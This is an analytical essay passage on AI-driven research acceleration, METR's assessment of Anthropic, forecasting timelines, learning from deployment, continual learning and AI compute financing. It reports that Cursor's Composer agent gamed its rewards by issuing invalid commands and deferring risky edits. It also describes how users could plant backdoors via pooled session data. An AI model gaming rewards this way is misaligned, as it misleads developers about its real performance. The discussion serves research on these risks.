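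When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation favors the lower estimate and the second favors the higher one, but there isn't enough public data to tell which is right.

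A single large improvement could also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who sees only the released models can argue that Claude Mythos brought one jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument is harder to sustain when the unreleased models are included, which moved the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump combined with a faster trend still fits the data. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that it matched the points quite well.

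Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring the best models, because Anthropic's models reach the top scores on a growing number of the tests in its index. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported the same difficulty with METR's evaluations of public models.

Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They based this judgement partly on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted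 to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR disclosed that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Outsiders are mostly trusting METR's judgement, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

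In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa describes a private version of the document with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. The 1.97 figure is practically the same finding as "not yet twice as fast", although it leaves a very different impression. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

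### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the rise, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Most of its reasons for the 80 percent figure are redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

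A trend can also steepen because researchers found a better way to train models, whether or not AI helped them find it. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onward. A separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, described the data best. It rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

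The most specific objection concerns compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute. Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company doubles experiment compute to match. With Greenblatt's exponents, research then runs twice as fast. Without the extra compute, it would have run 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, so the extra labour alone accounts for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50 percent at Anthropic.

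Both shares can be right because they measure different things. If Anthropic moved more chips to research because of AI, an explanation of why progress sped up can reasonably credit AI with the result. But a measure of self-sustaining acceleration has to hold compute fixed, so Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, runs the conversions in reverse to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. If better algorithms have doubled the pace of progress, algorithmic research must be running two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for October is a labour uplift of ten times.

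Cotra's estimate of ten is much higher than Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter, and closer to the twelve in the staff polls and the 6.7 that Kwa's simplest formula gives for 45 times as much code. Uplift may have grown that fast over the summer. But the polls and the line counts are the two measures with the worst record of exaggeration, and Cotra's estimate assumes that AI caused the doubling. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, Cotra's method gives a much lower estimate.

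### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, yet the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

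AI writes most of the code at two leading developers, but only one has found a clear speed-up. This is strong evidence against using the share of code as a measure of acceleration. The difference in pace may be real, perhaps because Anthropic's researchers had better models or handed more work to them. It may also come from the indexes, since METR's estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the scale used.

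A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This could still be consistent with the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI can do much of the work while the pace stays constant, because the pace would have dropped without it. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. An interview gives no measurements, though, so the steady index remains the better evidence for the period it covers.

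### What November changes in the September calibration

The calibration in the previous section found that research productivity rose 9 percent per index point, when about 15 percent was required. METR found that staff now report an uplift of twelve instead of four. But the index has also been rising faster, so this larger gain is spread over more points and may not close the gap.

Dprkay reads METR's new trend as 29 points a year, or about 17 points between the March survey and the October polls. If a point on Anthropic's index is equivalent to about one point on Epoch AI's, a threefold increase over 17 points is a little under 7 percent per point. If the pace rose only 1.4 times, the same seven months would cover about 12 points, and the gain would be 9 percent per point, the same as in September.

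Cotra's estimate gives a similar answer. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago and multiplies labour by ten today, the multiplier grew by about 8 percent for each of the 29 points. But with experiment compute fixed and as important as labour, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 4 percent per point.

The central result therefore holds, and on these figures the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. But the evidence that the uplift exists is now stronger. In September the 9 percent estimate depended on staff opinions. The models' scores are now a separate sign that something has sped up the work. The faster pace has also lasted for about a year, whereas the effect of a one-time doubling of everyone's output would have begun to fade. However, Anthropic kept adding people and chips during that year, so the data can't show what would have happened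 without them.

As before, the averages could hide a recent jump above 15 percent. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

### From a doubled pace to a date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave the November findings great weight. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

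In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) based their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mainly on how many times faster AI makes programmers, or the "uplift". They subtracted one from the uplift, estimated how long the result takes to double, and extended the trend. An uplift of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling, then 5, then 9. They hardly changed their forecast dates, and Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest arrival, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

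For November they turned METR's result into a single input. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of that in multiplicative terms, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had put the chance of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent. They then used several methods to get a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
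|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

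All of them now think developers will probably build a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless they deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support for their dates than it looks. Each method uses METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself, and these sources overlap, so an error in one would shift several dates in the same direction. Several methods also extend a short trend in a straight line or an exponential curve. The forecasters say this leaves out any speed-up from further automation, but it also leaves out bottlenecks that have not yet appeared.

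The earliest date depends most on the model's input of 1.7 for AI's contribution. When the forecasters also required that contribution to have been a 1.2-times speedup in May, the model's predictions moved later, because fewer of the remaining futures had automation growing so quickly. Crediting AI with half of a doubling, the top of Tadepalli's range, would lower the input to 1.4. Using METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace and its 80 percent share for AI would lower it to about 1.2.

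When a model gives a measured result less than a 4 percent chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 attributes nearly all of the error to the model, although METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The forecasters' own judgement is more cautious than the February date, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors. Their forecast is a reasonable account of what follows if METR's central estimate is right and the trend continues, but it adds little evidence for either assumption.

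## Estimating how much models learn from being used

METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic that came from use inside one company. Learning from use depends more on outside customers than the other channels do, because customers bring work that AI developers don't do themselves. Estimating its strength requires knowing how much of that work leaves a record good enough to train on, how much a model gains from the record, how fast the gain shrinks as more copies do similar work, and how long each round of use and training takes.

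### The case for learning on the job

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they can build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. A language model can do some of this within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved once it had Patel's rewrites to go on, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next session.

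Users can write instructions for a model's next session, which Patel compares to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Each student gets one attempt, which ends at the first mistake, and the teacher then writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. Patel doubts that any set of notes would let a later student play well on the first try.

A model capable of continual learning would retain what it learned, and its developer could run many copies of it. One copy might do accounts while another edits video, and if the developer could combine what they learned, a single model would have experience of both jobs. Ten thousand copies working for a year would gain ten thousand years of experience between them. Patel therefore thinks capability could rise sharply without further progress in algorithms, as one AI learned to do almost every job.

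Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that nothing else would produce such broad ability. Reed thinks that even if AI took over all AI research inside a data centre, it wouldn't learn to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease, because models get good at what they practise. Developers now add many skills by building practice environments, simulated tasks whose results can be scored. Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes an engineer spending a week on each failure observed in a leading model.

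To practice a job, a model needs either a record of the work or a chance to do it. For most jobs, the training data contain only descriptions and advice. Programming is the main exception, because published code is the work itself. Reed contrasts programming with the card game Dominion, since Claude can write compelling strategy advice for Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

Some of the missing data don't exist yet. For example, nobody can record how customers respond to a product until someone offers it to them. Reed concludes that developers can get such data only by putting AI to work in the economy, and that an AI improving itself against tests in a data centre would mostly get better at those tests.

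Patel's argument requires continual learning and a way to combine the results, while Reed's requires only that developers collect records of use and train the next model on them, which some already do.

### How Cursor trains on its users' responses

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described this process in unusual detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor uses programmers' responses to these suggestions to train the model.

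The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the cycle starts when the editor records which suggestions users accept. This record can be very simple. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of the cycle, the software logs an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds pass or the user edits something else.

Cursor then turns each record into a score, called a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

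0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward if it shows nothing whenever the chance is below 25 percent. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. The calculation is valid only for actions taken by the current version. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new responses before the next step. Each round took one and a half to two hours.

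The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, assuming both models had the same number of opportunities to make them. If users had accepted 25 of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Fewer unwanted suggestions make it easier to concentrate, but this improvement comes from better selection of when to make a suggestion. The figures don't show that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

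In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training in rounds of about five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's parameters and tests the new version before release. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the newer version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

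Rounds this short are weak evidence of how strong the loop is, because that depends on how quickly the gains shrink. About 1,750 five-hour rounds fit in a year. If each one improved a model by 0.1 percent and the gains compounded, the model would be nearly six times as good by the end of the year. If the first round brought 0.1 percent and each later gain was 1 percent smaller than the one before, the total improvement would level off at about 10 percent.

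Composer learned to exploit rewards based on real use, although Reed describes customers and the market as the only test that matters. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases. The company argues that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. This is plausible for failures that users notice within the hour, but that hour's reward doesn't reflect a bug that surfaces six months later.

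Composer 2.5, released in 2026, came close to the leading models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63.2 percent on Cursor's own benchmark, against 64.8 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. In another comparison, it cost $0.44 per task and Opus 4.7 cost $4.14. These scores don't measure how much the model learned from use, because Cursor trains its agents mainly in simulated coding environments. To isolate that effect, a developer would have to train two copies of one model with equal compute, give only one the users' responses, and test both on work that the usage logs don't cover.

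### Combining what separate copies learn

Cursor's users all work with the same model, and their responses go into one update. In Patel's scenario, each copy of the model changes as it works, and the developer has to merge the changes.

Combining what different copies of a model have learned is hard because a neural network spreads each skill over many parameters, and each parameter serves many skills. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.0. A copy that works in a law firm moves it to 1.4, and a copy that works in a warehouse moves it to 0.6. Averaging the two returns it to 1.0, which may erase what both copies learned. Training a single copy on one job after the other causes a related problem. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, so suddenly and completely that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

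One way to avoid the damage is to freeze the main model and train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each customer. Transformer likens adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual, however many are added. Each customer's improvements also stay with that customer.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes another approach, suggested by Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. Specialised agents would do jobs, and a central "hive mind" model would learn from their outputs in batches, through distillation. The developer would not need to reconcile the agents' parameters, but would still have to pay for the outputs, mix in enough old material to prevent forgetting, and keep one customer's secrets out of what another customer's copy learns.

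In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel accepts that pooling separately updated copies may be harder than updating one, but expects developers to solve this eventually. Separate copies are also expensive to run. Patel estimates that a large model of a common design uses its chips efficiently only if it processes more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A big company's staff and agents could keep a private copy that busy, but one person's copy might need over a hundred times as much compute for the same work.

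### The first thousand instances and the next

Even if the copies of a model pooled everything they learned, Patel expects that each additional copy would contribute less. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might encounter almost nothing new to the group. Patel suspects that the gains follow a power law in the number of running copies.

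Patel gives no exponent, so suppose that error falls as the number of instances to the power of −0.3. A thousand instances then cut the error to about 13 percent of its level with a single instance. The next thousand cut it only to about 10 percent. Other exponents give very different results:

| Assumed exponent | Error left with 1,000 instances | With 2,000 | With 1 million | Growth in instances that halves the error |
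|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 47% | 25% | 1,000-fold |
| −0.3 | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 10-fold |
| −0.5 | 3% | 2% | 0.1% | 4-fold |

A developer with good logs could estimate the exponent by comparing the results of training on a tenth of the sessions with those of training on all of them. The estimate would still be misleading if the developer measured error with something like the acceptance rate, which a model can raise without becoming more capable.

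How much models learn also depends on whether the instances do the same job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes more data of a familiar kind from data on skills that were missing altogether. With an exponent of −0.3, a million instances in one occupation would bring its error down to 1.6 percent. The same million spread evenly over a thousand unrelated occupations would bring the error in each down to 13 percent. Wide deployment adds most by covering many kinds of work, and a developer whose customers are nearly all programmers gets little of that variety.

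The power law can also be applied to the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose the law holds for accumulated experience, and that a better model attracts more use, which brings in experience faster. Since 1 percent more experience cuts error by about 0.3 percent, each 1 percent fall in error would have to attract more than 3.3 percent more use for the growth rate of experience to keep rising. Customers might respond that strongly for a while as they switch from a rival's model.

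But the test holds compute fixed, and more use needs more chips. If the amount of use stays constant, cumulative experience doubles in the second year, and the error falls by 19 percent that year, 11 percent in the third and 3 percent in the tenth. On these assumptions, learning from use alone can't sustain an acceleration. That also takes algorithms that learn more from each session, algorithms that run more instances on the same chips, or money to buy more chips.

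### Learning from less data

The most serious objection to Reed is that better algorithms could make most of this experience unnecessary. A person takes in roughly 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, and even ten trillion is 50,000 times as much. Bigger models won't close the gap, because in a standard formula for how performance depends on size and data, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same performance only to about a tenth.

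Replying to Patel's 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt expected that a model able to learn as much as a person does from the same amount of compute would become vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10^23 computing operations, and expected training runs to soon reach 10^27, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. Greenblatt also took this as a sign that such efficiency either won't come soon or will require more compute.

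Reed answers that efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant data. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that AI would need some data from each occupation but thinks developers could gather them in a few months. In its scenario, AI researchers in a data centre first discover an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. A trained model often does badly outside its field, but a learning algorithm usually works in other fields too. The algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, and the Transformer was designed for text but also works for sound and images.

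Reed doubts that researchers could recognise a good continual-learning algorithm without varied real problems to try it on. This is the weaker part of Reed's case, because AI companies can use their own research as a real problem and can invent demanding tests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests testing how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

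Reed's argument about time is stronger. If a job takes a person two years to learn, a thousand copies that pool their experience could put in the same number of working hours in an afternoon. But they couldn't find out that afternoon whether a drug prevents dementia or a company's strategy pays off. Running more copies would produce more of these results, but the first would still take years to arrive.

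The same distinction affects Forethought's claim that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration. Forethought reasons that a shortage makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If steps of 12, 9 and 6.75 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress would still accelerate. If each step instead included a six-month wait for outside results, they would take 18, 15 and 12.75 months, and no later step could take less than six. Forethought's reasoning therefore applies much better to algorithms that developers can test in hours than to abilities that take a long time to test in the real world.

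### Simulated practice

Developers can also try to simulate the work. Programming is well suited to this because one computer can simulate another almost exactly. Cursor found the person giving the instructions much harder to simulate, so it also trains on real sessions. Scoring the work is difficult even in programming. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

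Models can get much better at mathematics without being used by customers. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This is compatible with Reed's argument, since models can practise with proof-checking software. But it shows that a lack of customers need not hold back abilities that software can score, which Patel thinks include much of AI research.

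Researchers disagree about how far such training carries over to other work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge thinks a lasting gap between practice environments and reality is possible but unlikely, because training in those environments already improves performance elsewhere. The market for training data suggests the gap is still wide. Patel reported in June that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and scoring rules for tasks as specific as tidying up a Word document.

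In November Patel described a study that seems to count against Reed's argument. It compared training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better text explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the text came from filtering and from machine-written material, which AI researchers can produce without experts in other fields. But the study covered the phase in which models learn to predict text. Reed's argument is about later training, when models practise tasks, and the experts contribute mostly to that phase.

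### Whether notes are enough

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel has misidentified the problem. Lambert argued in 2025 that people don't need models that learn as humans do, because larger models with more context (the text a model can use during a session) will soon give results that look the same. Hardly anyone has put all the relevant documents and history of their job into a form that a model can read. Lambert used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to estimate that everything the newsletter had published would come to only about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already take in at once. Lambert therefore called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem".

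Patel replies that written summaries lose too much. When the coding agent Claude Code compressed a long session into a summary, it often undid an improvement he and the agent had worked out, because the summary left out the reason for it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz thinks simple remedies, such as writing the reason in a code comment, would cover many such cases. Lambert and Mowshowitz are probably right about preferences and facts about a project. Patel's saxophone example is better evidence about skills that are hard to put into words.

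The notes' effect on recursive self-improvement depends on where they end up. A file about one company's accounts makes the model more useful to that company but does nothing for the model's successor, unless the developer trains on the file or shares it with other copies. Good notes could therefore give customers most of what they want from continual learning while adding very little to the feedback loop. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) makes a loosely similar prediction, that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

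### Customers who withhold data and users who corrupt it

Many companies won't want a supplier to train on their work. Patel expects AI developers to offer discounts to customers who allow it, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. Reed thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as a country already using that power.

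If half of a large group of similar customers refuse to share their records, the power law's exponent of −0.3 implies that the error would be 23 percent higher. A developer could tolerate that increase. But if the only companies that know how to run a certain kind of factory refuse, the developer has no records of that work, and more data from other customers may not help.

Other users may supply data to do harm. Patel asks how a developer that pools learning from all its users would stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, someone might submit thousands of sessions that pair a rare phrase with an unsafe action. Routine tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include the phrase.

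Developers can limit how much any one account contributes and throw out sessions that look suspicious. The same calculation suggests that the loss of data would be tolerable, since discarding half of the sessions from a common occupation would again raise the error by 23 percent. Filtering would be harder in a specialised field where a few customers supply nearly all the data. No filter helps with problems like Composer's invalid commands, which arose from a badly chosen reward even though the users were honest.

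### Continual learning at the end of 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel was more cautious, guessing in December 2025 that developers would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching human learning might take another five to ten years.

Google's researchers had by then published two designs that update some of a model's parameters during use. Titans adds a small memory module that changes in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly to protect older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the estimated size of Google's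 largest model at the time. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Google hadn't tested whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

Continual learning works in narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones, and Bosch's machines produce too much data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. The continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. The models made only one well-defined kind of prediction, and people decided what they should learn.

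General-purpose models have not reached that point. In the September discussion, Millidge still listed failure to solve continual learning as one reason the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. In late November, Patel observed that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

Frequent retraining has arrived earlier than forecast. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo described a stage in which developers would add a training run on fresh data every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. The *AI 2027* scenario placed that stage in early 2027. By 2026, Cursor was retraining on fresh data several times a day, though only for programming.

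Patel's own timeline has shortened considerably. In the 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Earlier in 2026, Patel still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's new forecast relies mainly on automated research, with a minor role for experience from deployment. He now expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects better learning to follow from that. Kokotajlo made the same argument in 2025, when he gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. Patel is the best-known advocate of an intelligence explosion through deployment, but he now expects a different route to produce one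 first. This weakens the claim that AI must spread through the economy before it can become broadly capable, but it has less bearing on how much a model would gain from experience once it could learn that way.

### Safety checks on a model that keeps changing

Developers and governments have mostly planned to examine a model after training and before release, but daily updates would undermine that plan. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in early 2026 that if models keep learning after deployment, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." Most methods for making models behave safely also assume that the parameters stay fixed. Patel compares the problem to raising children, who will meet ideas their parents never prepared them for.

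At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a two-week evaluation would end about 67 versions after the one it examined. Patel proposes monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single check before release, and argues against fixing safety rules in law before anyone knows how the technology will work. Monthly inspections would cover about one version in 144. That would be enough to detect a slow drift in behaviour, but could miss a harmful change that appeared and disappeared between inspections.

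Cursor runs automated tests on every version before releasing it, so Patel is too quick to say that the moment before release will disappear. A developer could include safety tests in the same step. Those tests have to finish within hours, so they can repeat known checks but can't replace weeks of work by experts looking for new problems. Only a model that changed its parameters during a session would leave no time for testing.

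Learning from use would also give developers a reason not to delay releases. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel points out that if models learned mainly from customers, Mythos would have lost four months of experience, and a competitor with a weaker model could have used that time to catch up.

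## Tracing how customers' spending becomes compute

A model can also help build its successor by bringing in revenue. Customers pay to use it, and the developer spends part of the revenue on more compute, which it can use to train a better model that customers will pay more for. This loop works even if the model learns nothing from its users and does no research.

Developers mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies have to build the data centres before the rent comes in, and investors and lenders provide much of the money to do so. They base their funding on what they expect AI to earn, so they can stop providing it while customers are still paying.

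### What customers pay

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, though even 47 percent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's annual rate of revenue was over $40 billion by August, three times what it was a year before. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. The companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

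Only some of this growth is part of the feedback loop. Revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many possible customers haven't yet adopted the existing ones (You and Bye). Some of Anthropic's growth also came from customers it took from OpenAI. In spring 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year once it had less market share left to take, or would slow towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Growth in the third quarter points towards the slower rate.

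Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, or about 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that this spending had risen 382 percent in a year, so it was about $2 billion a year earlier, or one and a half times revenue. Investors were paying for Anthropic's compute in 2025, and by late 2026 customers paid enough to cover it. Revenue didn't quite cover the company's other expenses as well, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

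### What investors advance

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Another $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. If compute continues to take 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion in annual revenue to pay for that, roughly three times its current revenue.

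Developers make such promises because data centres take time to build, but the promises are risky because nobody knows how fast revenue will grow. technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold growth and got fivefold. Suppose a developer earning $10 billion expects $100 billion next year and commits $60 billion of it to compute. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, the compute bill alone exceeds the company's revenue.

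Lenders have accepted some of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme Anthropic announced when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the unprotected part. The lower rate saves $660 million a year on the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75 percent, though Broadcom's promise may account for only part of that saving, because the protected lenders also get repaid first.

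The cloud companies spend more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their combined capital spending, on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

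Companies worldwide were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI data centres and chips, while customers paid a little under $200 billion a year for generative AI. The five-to-one ratio overstates the dependence on investors, because many of the chips are used for other profitable work, such as choosing which advertisements people see. But a large part of the loop still relies on expected revenue.

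### The share-price falls of autumn 2026

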